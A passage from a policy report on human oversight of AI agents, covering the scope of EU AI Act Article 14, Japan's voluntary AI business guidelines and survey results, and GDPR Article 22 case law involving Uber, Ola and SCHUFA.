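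While the harmonised standards are being prepared, providers can use national guidance, such as the guide to Article 14 that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published in December 2025. Following the guide does not give a provider the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

### Which agents the duty covers

The Act has no separate category for AI agents, so the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. European Commission officials take this position on the page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though they call their views on agents preliminary. An agent falls under Article 14 only if it is a high-risk system, either because it is part of certain regulated products or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and border control.

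Other parts of the Act cover more agents. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. If the furniture agent chats with a supplier's sales clerk, for example, it may have to disclose that it is an AI, but this doesn't give the manager a chance to refuse the order.

A hiring agent will usually be high-risk. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission interprets "evaluating candidates" broadly, to include scoring and ranking. The AI can be high-risk without making the final decision, as long as it appreciably influences the outcome. For example, the Commission classes a tool that ranks the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk even though recruiters are free to disagree with it, because the rankings are a primary input to their decision.

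A company cannot avoid Article 14 just by involving a person. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for some minor tasks, such as a narrow procedural step or preparation for someone else's assessment, but not if the system profiles people. Human involvement may help show that a task is minor but isn't enough by itself.

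This is a sensible safeguard against rubber-stamping. Under the risk test used by Japan's Digital Agency, having an official judge the output counts toward a lower risk rating. The EU's draft requires a human reviewer as a safeguard because the use is high-risk.

Under the Commission's draft, authorities would assess linked agents as one system if their combined purpose is high-risk. For example, one agent might read CVs, another compare them with the job description and a third write the rejections. The three could be assessed together even if the provider argued that none of them makes a hiring decision alone.

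| What the agent does | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants and sends rejections | High-risk | It evaluates and filters candidates |
| Converts CVs into one file format without scoring them | Probably exempt | It performs a preparatory task |
| Buys office chairs | Not high-risk | The use is not on the list |
| Writes and edits ordinary business software | Usually not high-risk | The use is not on the list |
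| Assesses a company's finances for credit | Not high-risk | The credit category covers people, not companies |
| Ranks self-employed workers for customers | High-risk | It affects individuals' access to work |
| Performs "any office task" | Disputed | It depends on how the provider presents the agent |

Even a purchasing agent can be high-risk. Under a footnote in the draft, a tool that evaluates tenders does not become high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one. But the tool must judge the proposal, not the person. The furniture agent is not high-risk if it compares quotes for assembling desks. If it rejects a self-employed carpenter after scoring her work history, however, it is probably selecting a worker, and Article 14 would apply.

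### The dispute over general-purpose agents

The last row of the table is the hardest case. Suppose a vendor sells a general-purpose office agent, and a customer uses it to rank job applicants. It isn't obvious which of them must provide the oversight Article 14 requires, because the vendor never mentioned hiring and the customer didn't write any of the software.

Under the draft guidelines, the answer would often be the vendor. The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of an agent's intended purpose if the vendor presents the agent as broadly useful and does not consistently limit or exclude those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid using the agent for hiring wouldn't be enough if the vendor's advertisements show it sorting CVs.

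The vendor's best counterargument is that the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider" and specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that never mentioned hiring can say it specified no such use. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the draft significantly broadens the practical scope of the high-risk rules.

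The Commission's reading is practical because without it, a vendor could avoid Article 14 by staying vague about what its product is for. The vendor is also the party that can add a hold or change the screen. But under this reading, a vendor might have to prepare for exams, loans, hiring and border control when most of its customers want help with email. That would be expensive, and oversight designed for every possible use might fit none of them well.

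Vendors will probably respond by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. Responsibility may then move to the customer, because under Article 25 a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A small employer could become responsible for an agent's design, which it cannot change, because it used the agent to choose staff.

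It is also unclear what counts as changing the purpose. A firm that connects the agent to its recruitment system and writes detailed scoring rules has a weak case for denying that it changed the agent's purpose. An employee who pastes in ten CVs and asks for the best three has done much less, but the applicants face a similar risk. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that should address such cases.

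Public statements leave the matter open. *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described agents that way in April 2026, while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks. The draft guidelines published a month later are more specific, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. On balance, the Commission's reading fits the Act's protective purpose better, while the vendor's reading is closer to the definition's wording.

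### Does the article require oversight that works?

The most serious objection to Article 14 is that it requires that effective oversight be possible, not that anyone achieve it. Paragraph 1 requires that people be able to oversee the system, and paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable them to understand and override it. A provider could meet both requirements with good controls that no recruiter uses. The rule on automation bias has the same weakness, because a provider can make recruiters aware of the bias without making them better at resisting it. In the Pakistani trial, for example, planted errors still misled the trained physicians.

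Defenders of the Act can answer that other provisions supplement Article 14. The employer must appoint competent people to oversee the system, support them and follow the provider's instructions, while the provider must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An employer whose recruiter approves everything without reading it may therefore breach Article 26 even if the provider has met its own duties.

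This is a good answer on paper, but it divides responsibility between the vendor and the employer. The vendor can point to the override button and the employer to the recruiter's training certificate, but neither has to show how many wrongful rejections the recruiter catches. To find out, an authority would have to test the product and the workplace together, for example by planting faulty rejections in the recruiter's queue.

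One complaint about Article 14 is that it gives no way to measure whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments. An experiment gives better evidence, but it costs more, and its result may not hold in another workplace or after the system changes.

A single required score would not solve this, because catching 75% of errors might be acceptable when applicants can easily appeal but dangerous when a mistake could injure someone. A standard could instead specify the test method, requiring providers to plant a minimum number of errors under a realistic workload and publish the share that reviewers catch. Such a rule would fit naturally in the draft standard's section on testing for automation bias.

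Outside biometrics, Article 14 accepts forms of oversight other than approving every action, and paragraph 3 lets oversight vary with the system. The objection that people cannot approve actions as fast as agents take them is therefore not decisive. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the Polish legal publication In Principle, describes a form of oversight in which people control a system as a whole. In its example, an AI system decides on pay raises, and the overseer checks that the overall results stay within a set level of parity rather than examining each decision.

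Checking overall results would reveal a hiring agent that rejects far more women than men, but it would not help one woman whose CV the agent misread, because a single error barely changes the totals. Individual rejections therefore need review too, at least when the agent's confidence is low or the applicant disputes the decision.

Software could also continuously check whether human oversight remains available and effective, as one contribution suggests in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion Phiri opened on a Commission forum. This could work for simple facts, such as whether a reviewer is on duty or has approved 60 cases in a minute. It works less well if the software also decides which cases a person sees, because an authority would then need to test that filter too.

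Some people doubt the premise of Article 14. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports the concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot see how a model reached its result. The Act addresses this by requiring output that the overseer can interpret, though Green found that explanations do not reliably solve the problem. As with the furniture manager, review is easier to defend when the recruiter has her own information, such as a reference or a conversation with the applicant.

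### The delay and firms' preparations

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many high-risk duties would have begun.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
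| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

For systems already on the market when the rules begin, the Act will generally apply only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor selling a hiring agent therefore has a reason to launch early, but it may lose this exemption if it keeps giving the agent new powers. Systems for public authorities must comply even if their design does not change, and their deadline in the European Commission's draft guidelines is 2 August 2030.

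Much less is known about how firms are preparing. Through the voluntary AI Pact, the Commission invites providers and deployers to meet key obligations early. Joining shows a firm's interest, but it isn't evidence that the firm has added a working stop function to its product.

Law firms have mostly advised clients to keep working on compliance. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* tells businesses to update their compliance plans to reflect the extra time. The National Law Review warns against reading the amendment as a broad pause. William Fry, an Irish law firm, says the amendment sends companies a mixed signal, because it gives them more time but barely changes their duties. This advice comes from firms that sell compliance work, and it can't show whether their clients slowed down.

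The delay could have had either effect. A vendor short of engineers may have moved them to features customers were asking for. Another may have welcomed the extra time because it didn't want to build controls twice, once from its own reading of Article 14 and again when the standard arrived. Researchers could look for a slowdown by comparing releases of hiring agents with releases of similar agents outside the high-risk list, before and after the Commission proposed the delay.

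A vendor that starts today can organize its quality management around a finished standard, but it has only a draft standard for the recruiter's screen, the hold on rejections and the limit on her workload. Paperwork is therefore likely to advance faster than product design, and a survey of whether firms are "preparing for the AI Act" would count both as progress.

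## Whether firms follow guidelines

Japan's internal affairs ministry surveyed firms about the *AI Guidelines for Business* in 2024 and again in the autumn of 2025. Most of those that answered knew the guidelines, but the published results don't show whether any of these firms changed how an AI agent works.

### The survey of October 2025

The internal affairs ministry ran the second survey online from 15 October to 7 November 2025. It received 120 responses from 112 firms, because a few firms answered more than once. All the firms belonged to one of five industry bodies: the Japan Deep Learning Association, the Japan Information Technology Services Industry Association, the Japan Institute of Information Technology, the AI Governance Association and the ITU Association of Japan. AI business users sent 66 of the responses, AI providers 38 and AI developers 10.

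In 81% of the responses, the department that answered knew of the guidelines. In 35%, the company also shared or used them throughout the organization. About 46% of respondents, or roughly 55, reported using the guidelines in AI governance work.

The secretariat's December 2025 paper lists the most common uses. Respondents could give more than one.

| What respondents did with the guidelines | Responses |
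|---|---|
| Wrote or updated internal rules | 41 |
| Shared them inside the organization as a reference | 30 |
| Reviewed AI risks and picked out the most important | 23 |
| Passed relevant points to other firms or departments | 12 |
| Used them as training material | 11 |
| Consulted them for contracts, quality control and similar arrangements with outsiders | 10 |

If these counts come from all 120 responses, about a third of respondents wrote or updated a rule with the guidelines in mind, or three-quarters of those that used the guidelines at all. The number of responses counted may be slightly lower, since the December paper gives 31 October as the closing date.

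This is a respectable result for a voluntary document. A written rule is also a useful start, because a company must decide it wants an approval step before it can ask a vendor for one. But the 41 could include both a company that now requires a manager's approval for large orders and one that only told its staff not to paste customers' names into a chatbot.

Respondents' examples mostly concern documents and meetings. One firm added points from the guidelines to its information security risk assessment, and another holds a study session every quarter. In the example closest to product design, a firm's teams read the guidelines together at the start of each development project, but nothing shows what they went on to build.

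### What the published answers leave out

The ministry also asked respondents to pick up to five aspects of AI governance that mattered most to them. They chose security 67 times and human judgment 18 times, which put human judgment eighth of the 18 aspects. The wording may have lowered the count for human judgment, because the survey presented it as a matter of fairness, as the guidelines do. A firm worried about an agent's purchases could easily have chosen safety or proper use instead.

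Firms were then asked what measures they had taken on each aspect they chose. The answers on human judgment could show whether any firm had built an approval step, but the ministry's published summary omits them. Publishing even those few answers would be more informative than another awareness figure.

"Use" is a loose measure too. An official explained in 総務省's *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回）議事概要* (2026), the minutes of the ministry's AI governance committee, that the survey left respondents to decide what the word meant. Ochiai, a committee member, thought the true figure might be higher than 46%, because security standards for the financial industry already include parts of the guidelines, and a bank that follows those standards may be using the guidelines without knowing it. His point is fair, but a higher figure would not measure software either.

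The sample probably biases the figure the other way. Firms that join an AI governance association are already interested in the subject, and members that have never read the guidelines have little reason to answer a survey about them. A third of respondents already developed, provided or used advanced AI such as agents, and another 39% were considering it. JIPDEC surveyed 1,107 Japanese companies in January 2026 and found that 60% were still preparing to use AI as an organization. The two surveys asked different questions, but the ministry's respondents look well ahead of ordinary firms in adopting AI.

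The survey's timing limits it even more, because it closed almost five months before version 1.2 added advice on agents. None of the firms in the 46% could have been following that advice.

### Little sign of a trend

The first survey by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), in October 2024, gives a rough comparison. Its results, *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), cover 80 responses from 70 firms, 61% of them in IT and communications.

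| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80 | 120 |
| Industry bodies | 3 | 5 |
| Department knew of the guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Shared or used across the company | 19% | 35% |
| Had used them in AI governance | 40% | 46% |

The rise in use from 40% to 46% could easily be chance. Even if both groups had been random samples, two surveys of this size could differ by up to about 14 percentage points with no real change. The rise in company-wide sharing is too large to dismiss as chance, but the ministry added the AI Governance Association to the sample in 2025, and its members are the firms most likely to share such a document.

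In the 2024 survey, just over half of respondents knew of the checklist and worksheet, but only seven of the 80 had used them. This is discouraging because a firm would write down its own approval rules in the worksheet. The question about these tools does not appear in the list published for 2025.

### Why firms hold back

Both surveys asked what difficulties firms had using the guidelines, but neither directly asked non-users why they had not used them. The ministry followed up the first survey with interviews.

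Length was a common complaint in the survey and interviews, according to the ministry's February 2025 summary. One respondent tried to read the guidelines and gave up. Another, a business user, objected to having to go through material meant for developers. Several found the text too abstract to pass on to colleagues. One had made a risk assessment sheet but could not find an objective standard for deciding when a use of AI should go ahead. A firm would have the same trouble deciding which of an AI agent's actions should wait for a person's approval.

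Other firms were unsure which advice applied to them. Some companies that build systems for clients count as AI providers under the guidelines but in practice work almost entirely as users. Experts who advise the ministries had similar doubts about agents. On 5 March 2026, less than four weeks before version 1.2 came out, a member of the economy ministry's panel was still asking for basic guidance on how to divide responsibility between agents and people. In February, a member of the governance committee had asked who would watch an agent in real time and cut it off if necessary. An official replied that the ministries might have to add a fourth role, the "AI operator".

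Shorter and clearer guidelines would help with these problems, but not with cost. In the 2024 survey, one firm wrote that adopting the guidelines in trial projects raised costs and currently benefited neither the customer nor itself. An AI provider worried that following the guidelines could put it at a disadvantage, because they have no legal force and many competitors probably give them little weight. The provider also found it hard to get developers and users to do their share. These firms see the cost C of human review in every project but are uncertain about the loss L it might prevent.

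Some customers give suppliers a reason to comply. One vendor complained in 2024 that several client companies had asked it to follow the guidelines faithfully, although the ministries never meant them to be applied that way. This complaint is some of the clearest evidence that the guidelines can influence a supplier. The number of respondents that had used them in arrangements with outsiders rose from one in 2024 to ten in 2025. Part of the rise may come from a change in the question, which asked about citing the guidelines in 2024 and about consulting them in 2025.

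Sudo, who chairs the committee's parent council, told the February meeting that municipal officials read the guidelines closely, partly because they have to explain their AI plans to local assemblies. These officials wanted more detail on system design and security, while many companies wanted less text.

### What the ministries did about it

The secretariat's December paper grouped the complaints under four headings: too long, hard to search, hard to understand and too little incentive. Besides the guide, videos and chatbot described earlier, the secretariat suggested an award for good practice.

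By March 2026, the ministries had chosen two main tools. Their summary of the update describes a handbook for organizations new to AI governance and a chatbot that finds the relevant passages for each role. According to Minoda's newsletter, both are now available, though the handbook is a draft.

These tools address the first three complaints but do little about the fourth. The measures in the March summary don't include the award, which was the only proposal aimed at incentives. The award would have appealed mostly to large firms that want to improve their reputations anyway. A vendor that thinks approval steps will reduce its sales won't change its mind just because a chatbot helps it find the passage on human judgment faster.

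The ministries weakened the clause that would have been easiest to check. The proposal to make human approval mandatory for high-risk operations remained in softer form until mid-February. 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和7年度更新内容（案）* (2026), a draft summary dated 16 February, still refers to mechanisms that make human judgment mandatory, but the 12 March version refers only to mechanisms that involve human judgment. At the February meeting, a committee member warned that adding ever more text about risks could restrict business too much, but the minutes do not link this remark to the change.

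### Company accounts and the government's own reports

Company case studies could provide details that a survey can't, because firms have room to describe their products. For version 1.2, the ministries updated the case studies in the appendix by NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT DATA, and added IBM and Amazon Web Services. According to the ministries' summary, they cover how firms analyze risk, organize their staff and revise their rules. IBM describes a board that oversees responsible technology, and Amazon Web Services describes an eight-point policy and a certificate for its AI management system. Neither account specifies which actions an agent must hold for a person to review, though both could reasonably reassure a customer.

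SoftBank told the governance committee that it uses the guidelines as criteria for checking AI projects, as a basis for decisions at risk review meetings and as a standard for internal audits. A project check can change a product because it takes place while engineers are still working on it. The minutes contain no figure for how often these checks led a team to add a stop or limit an agent's access, which would be evidence of how the guidelines affect design.

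The AI Governance Association built a self-assessment tool partly on the guidelines and combines its members' results. It found that members were weakest in areas such as transparency and staffing, then held study sessions on those subjects. This is a sensible way to use a voluntary standard, although the members grade themselves. Fujitsu has turned the ten principles into *karuta*, a traditional Japanese card game, which it has used with its own researchers and with schoolchildren.

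The government also collects reports from its own ministries on their generative AI systems. When a Digital Agency advisory board discussed these reports on 10 March 2026, officials said that use was growing, including with information not meant for the public, and that few projects so far counted as high-risk (minutes, デジタル庁, *第 3 回 先進的 AI 利活用アドバイザリーボード*, 2026).

Board members were not satisfied with the reports. One, Torisawa, said the information was so coarse that he could not tell what the government should do next, and he wanted the government to move from counting systems to analyzing them. Another asked for details of what ministries used the systems for, because an error matters more in policymaking than in a routine search. The agency agreed to look into collecting more information about uses and models. Nobody in the recorded discussion mentioned how many systems require an official's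 approval for an action, or how often officials refuse it.

The board did discuss the reporting step that the agency included in its June rules for agents whose output nobody judges. These reports could eventually provide better data than the company survey, since each one covers a particular agent and what it does. But officials would still have to recognize which of their agents they need to report.

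At the same meeting, Kawasaki, the agency's parliamentary secretary, said he feared that having people check the risks of generative AI would become too much work to sustain. Officials must not type confidential information into a prompt, for example, and he suggested that the system itself could block such prompts. The rule would then no longer depend on staff remembering it. A ministry could enforce approval in the same way, by using software that cannot send money until an official has released the payment.

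### Voluntary schemes elsewhere

Other voluntary schemes require firms to disclose more than Japan's guidelines do. One is a reporting framework that the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has run since February 2025. It covers the code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI, which the G7 countries agreed on in the Hiroshima AI Process. Organizations answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank.

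Customers and researchers can compare firms' published answers, which they can't do with a Japanese worksheet that stays in a company's files. But the firms write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not test their products. None of the questionnaire's seven sections is devoted to human oversight. They cover subjects such as risk evaluation, information security and labels for AI-generated content. A developer can mention human review, but it doesn't have to report which of its agents' actions are held for approval or how many a reviewer refused.

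The framework is also little help to companies that buy and use agents, because it is aimed at developers of advanced systems. In the ministry's 2024 survey, only 29 of 80 respondents had heard of the Hiroshima principles for such developers, and more than half knew of no international AI guidelines.

The United States provides a stricter test of voluntary promises. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including on safety testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to rate each company on public evidence that it had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

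A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Firms have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the low scores may reflect poor disclosure as much as poor conduct. A customer who has only public information can't tell the two apart.

These companies had made specific public promises to the US government. A Japanese firm that reads the guidelines has promised nothing and faces none of that pressure, so it would be surprising if it did better. The comparison is loose, though, because none of the eight commitments concerned human approval of an agent's actions.

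### A soft rule that companies did follow

The best argument for soft law in Japan is the example of company boards. In 2015 the Tokyo Stock Exchange introduced a corporate governance code that requires listed companies to comply with each principle or explain publicly why they do not. One principle called for at least two independent directors, meaning outside directors with no ties that might compromise their judgment.

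By the exchange's yearly counts, the share of companies in its top section with two or more independent directors rose from about 22% in 2014 to about 48% in 2015, 80% in 2016 and 91% in 2018. No authority could fine a company for having too few, so the increase suggests that firms will follow some rules that carry no penalty.

The code also shows how much the wording of a soft rule matters. In 2015 it set a minimum of two independent directors and let each company decide whether they should make up a third of its board. The share of companies that had reached one-third rose from about 6% in 2014 to only 23% in 2016. In 2021 the exchange revised the code to make one-third the standard for its new top market, Prime. About 73% of top-section companies met that level in 2021, and about 92% of Prime companies did in 2022.

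Other factors explain part of this pattern. A third of the board is usually more than two people, so it takes longer to reach, and the Prime market left out some companies that had been in the old top section. Still, companies moved fastest toward the number stated in the text and much more slowly toward the one left to their judgment. Japan's AI guidelines leave every such number to the firm, including how large an order should be before it waits for a manager.

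Binding rules also reinforced the code. The exchange's listing rules require companies to comply or explain, and the exchange can act against those that do neither. From May 2015, company law also required large listed companies without any outside director to explain to shareholders why having one would be inappropriate, which was hard to justify. Investors could vote against the chief executive, and advisory firms told them when to do so. It's impossible to say how much of the rise the code would have produced alone.

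### Whether the same method could work for AI agents

| | Corporate governance code | AI guidelines for business |
|---|---|---|
| What the text fixes | A minimum number of independent directors | No amount or type of action that must wait for a person |
| Where a company must answer | In a public report, under the listing rules | Nowhere |
| Who can act on the answer | Shareholders, by voting | Customers, if they ask and have a choice of vendor |
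| What an outsider can verify | The directors' names and number | Whether a stop exists, given access to the product |

Japan could copy the first two rows fairly easily. The guidelines could call for an agent to hold every payment above a limit set by the customer, and vendors would have to state publicly that their agents do this or explain why not. The furniture buyer could compare vendors before choosing one, then test the claim by setting a limit of ¥1,000 and asking the agent to order a box of pens for ¥2,000. A vendor whose agent can only fill a shopping cart and never pay could give that as its reason for not having a limit.

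Stop mechanisms are nearly as easy to count as directors, but the judgment of the people who operate them is harder to measure. Suppose two employers both declare that a recruiter approves every rejection by their hiring agents. Both declarations are true, but one recruiter reads 40 applications a day and the other clicks through 2,000. Requiring employers to disclose the number of cases per reviewer would expose the difference in workload. Employers could also plant errors as a test and disclose the share that reviewers catch, but a firm that designs its own test can choose errors that are easy to catch.

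Company boards can also meet formal requirements without providing real oversight. Toshiba set up board committees with outside directors in 2003, long before the code, and many people regarded it as a model of good governance. Its executives nevertheless overstated profits for years, until the scandal became public in 2015. The company's former finance chief chaired the audit committee, which was supposed to catch such things. Toshiba would have scored well on a count of outside directors, much as an employer would score well on a count of approval steps even if its recruiter never read the applications.

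The other difficulty is that the people an agent affects may not read the disclosure or be able to act on it. Shareholders read governance reports because their own money is at stake, and together they can remove a board. Similarly, a company that buys a purchasing agent loses money on a bad order and can switch vendors. Job applicants can't vote out an employer's hiring agent, and few would look up its disclosure before applying. "Comply or explain" could therefore lead a vendor to build a stop into the furniture agent, but for the hiring agent, someone would have to read the explanations for applicants, such as a labor ministry, a union or a large job site that refuses listings from employers with poor answers.

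## What binding duties of human review have changed

The effects of Article 14 cannot be examined yet, because authorities cannot enforce it before December 2027. Other binding rules have been in force for longer, but each is comparable to only part of Article 14. Some restrict decisions that no person has reviewed, and others make people confirm their own payments.

| Law | What it demands | How close it is to Article 14 |
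|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018 | A person's involvement in serious decisions about people, with exceptions | Similar aim, but it binds the organization that decides rather than the firm that designs the software |
| New York City's Local Law 144, since July 2023 | A yearly bias audit of some automated hiring tools | Similar products, but no duty of human review |
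| South Korea's AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Human supervision of "high-impact" AI | Closest in wording, but very new |
| The EU's strong customer authentication, since September 2019 | The payer's confirmation of most electronic payments | Reaches the product itself, but checks identity rather than judgment |

The first two laws are the better guide to how an employer might behave under the EU Act, and the payment rules to what happens when a law applies to the software itself.

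### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The usual examples are refusing someone a loan or a job. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so a rejected applicant doesn't have to invoke it for it to apply.

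An organization may still leave the decision to a machine if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. These rules don't cover the furniture agent because an order for chairs is not a decision about a person.

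An employer that uses an AI agent for hiring can comply with Article 22 of the GDPR in two ways. It can let the agent decide, rely on an exception and deal with complaints afterwards. Or it can have a recruiter confirm every rejection, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. The second way takes very little work if the recruiter only has to click.

European data protection authorities saw this problem early. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš 2023), a commentary on the Dutch case law, their guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This test does not cover the recruiter's workload or her motive to object.

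### Two reviewers at Uber

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behavior, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Uber instructed them, in internal protocols, to consider facts besides the software's output.

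On paper, this was about as strong as the two-person check that Article 14 requires for face matches. The court still held that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those three drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, which the court accepted as plausible evidence of real human intervention.

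The court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. The lower court had found the same reviews sufficient. A company reading both rulings would have trouble predicting how much review is enough, but would know it needs records of what its reviewers did.

A court has good reason to look for an interview, because the driver may have information the software lacks. Perhaps he shared a phone with a relative, or a faulty GPS signal made an honest trip look false. But an interview is weak evidence of judgment if the reviewer confirms the software's finding every time. A court that examines four drivers' files can't tell how often that happens. It would need the risk team's results over many cases, including some where Uber knew the software was wrong.

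The appeal court ruled on two linked cases the same day. One concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers had asked about ride allocation, an earning profile and a "fraud probability score", according to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*. Across the cases, the court treated several such processes, including assigning rides and calculating prices, as automated decisions. Article 22 therefore applied to systems that make thousands of decisions an hour, too many for any risk team to review one by one.

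### What Uber did next

The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind its decisions and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had lost their work. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks, but the court found that these concerns could not justify withholding everything.

Six months later, Uber had still not fully complied. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an EU agency's record of the case, reports that a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties over two drivers, covering 146 days, plus €4,000 for each further day. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court accepted Uber's explanation to a third driver.

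The €584,000 in penalties went to the drivers and mattered to them, but it can hardly have mattered to Uber, whose 2023 revenue of about $37 billion came to roughly that amount every nine minutes. Because the penalties were for withholding explanations, Uber could have stopped them by writing two letters with better explanations, without changing how its risk team worked.

In a newer Dutch case, the foundation WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber still sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human involvement, in breach of Article 22. The foundation's economic consultants estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These are one side's claims, and Uber may have a defense for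 its pricing that it lacked for its account closures.

If the foundation wins, Uber is unlikely to hire people to approve each fare. It is more likely to change the data its software uses, rely on one of the exceptions, or give drivers a way to contest their pay. Any of these could help drivers, but only the last would add human judgment, and only after the software had set the pay.

Another weakness, Metikoš points out, is that the Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, although Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. On the Dutch reading, a company that adds a sufficiently active reviewer avoids both the restriction in Article 22 and the duty to explain the software's logic. The applicant then gets a human decision but may never learn how much the software contributed to it. The final EU AI Act includes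 a separate right to an explanation, in Article 86, for many decisions that rely on high-risk systems.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

A company can also keep the software and the person in separate firms. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts and sells them to banks and other businesses, whose staff or systems decide whom to accept. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a consumer who was refused credit because of such a score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind it and erase the data. The dispute reached an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

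In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision, the National Law Review reports. The CJEU rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

The facts made this conclusion fairly easy to reach. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the Wiesbaden court had said a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also worried that consumers would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. They could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

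Under this reasoning, what happens in practice matters more than job titles. Suppose the hiring agent gives 400 applicants a low score and a recruiter rejects 396 of them. The employer can say that a person made every decision, but the pattern resembles the one in Wiesbaden. The vendor may not be in SCHUFA's position, however. If it processes the applications only on the employer's behalf, the employer would have to answer for the decision.

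A follow rate of 99% means the recruiter rarely overrides the score, which doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping. The Court's test measures reliance on the score, not the quality of the review, so it could encourage an employer to have the recruiter advance a few low-scored applicants each week.

SCHUFA responded to the ruling by saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. That may well be true of many lenders, but a lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to say so even if it isn't true, and consumers can't easily check. SCHUFA has also developed a simpler score based on twelve criteria, which makes a refusal easier to understand but doesn't add a person to the decision.

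### Explanations, fines and attempts to loosen the article

Later cases have continued in this direction. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data in terms she could understand, and that providing a complicated formula was not enough.

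German authorities have fined companies for similar failures. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its software rejected a credit card application and the bank would not give the customer specific reasons. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining why its software had rejected creditworthy applicants.

The legal maximum is far higher, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Article 22 therefore already carries a larger potential fine (F) than the AI Act will for breaches of human oversight. The difficulty is the chance of getting caught (p). An authority can spot a missing explanation by reading one letter, but to prove that a reviewer is rubber-stamping decisions, it has to investigate how she works, so it isn't surprising that these fines have punished poor explanations.

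The same difference appears in Uber's case. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards. An inspector can establish where the data went and which legal document covered the transfer, but would find it much harder to establish how carefully two employees paid attention.

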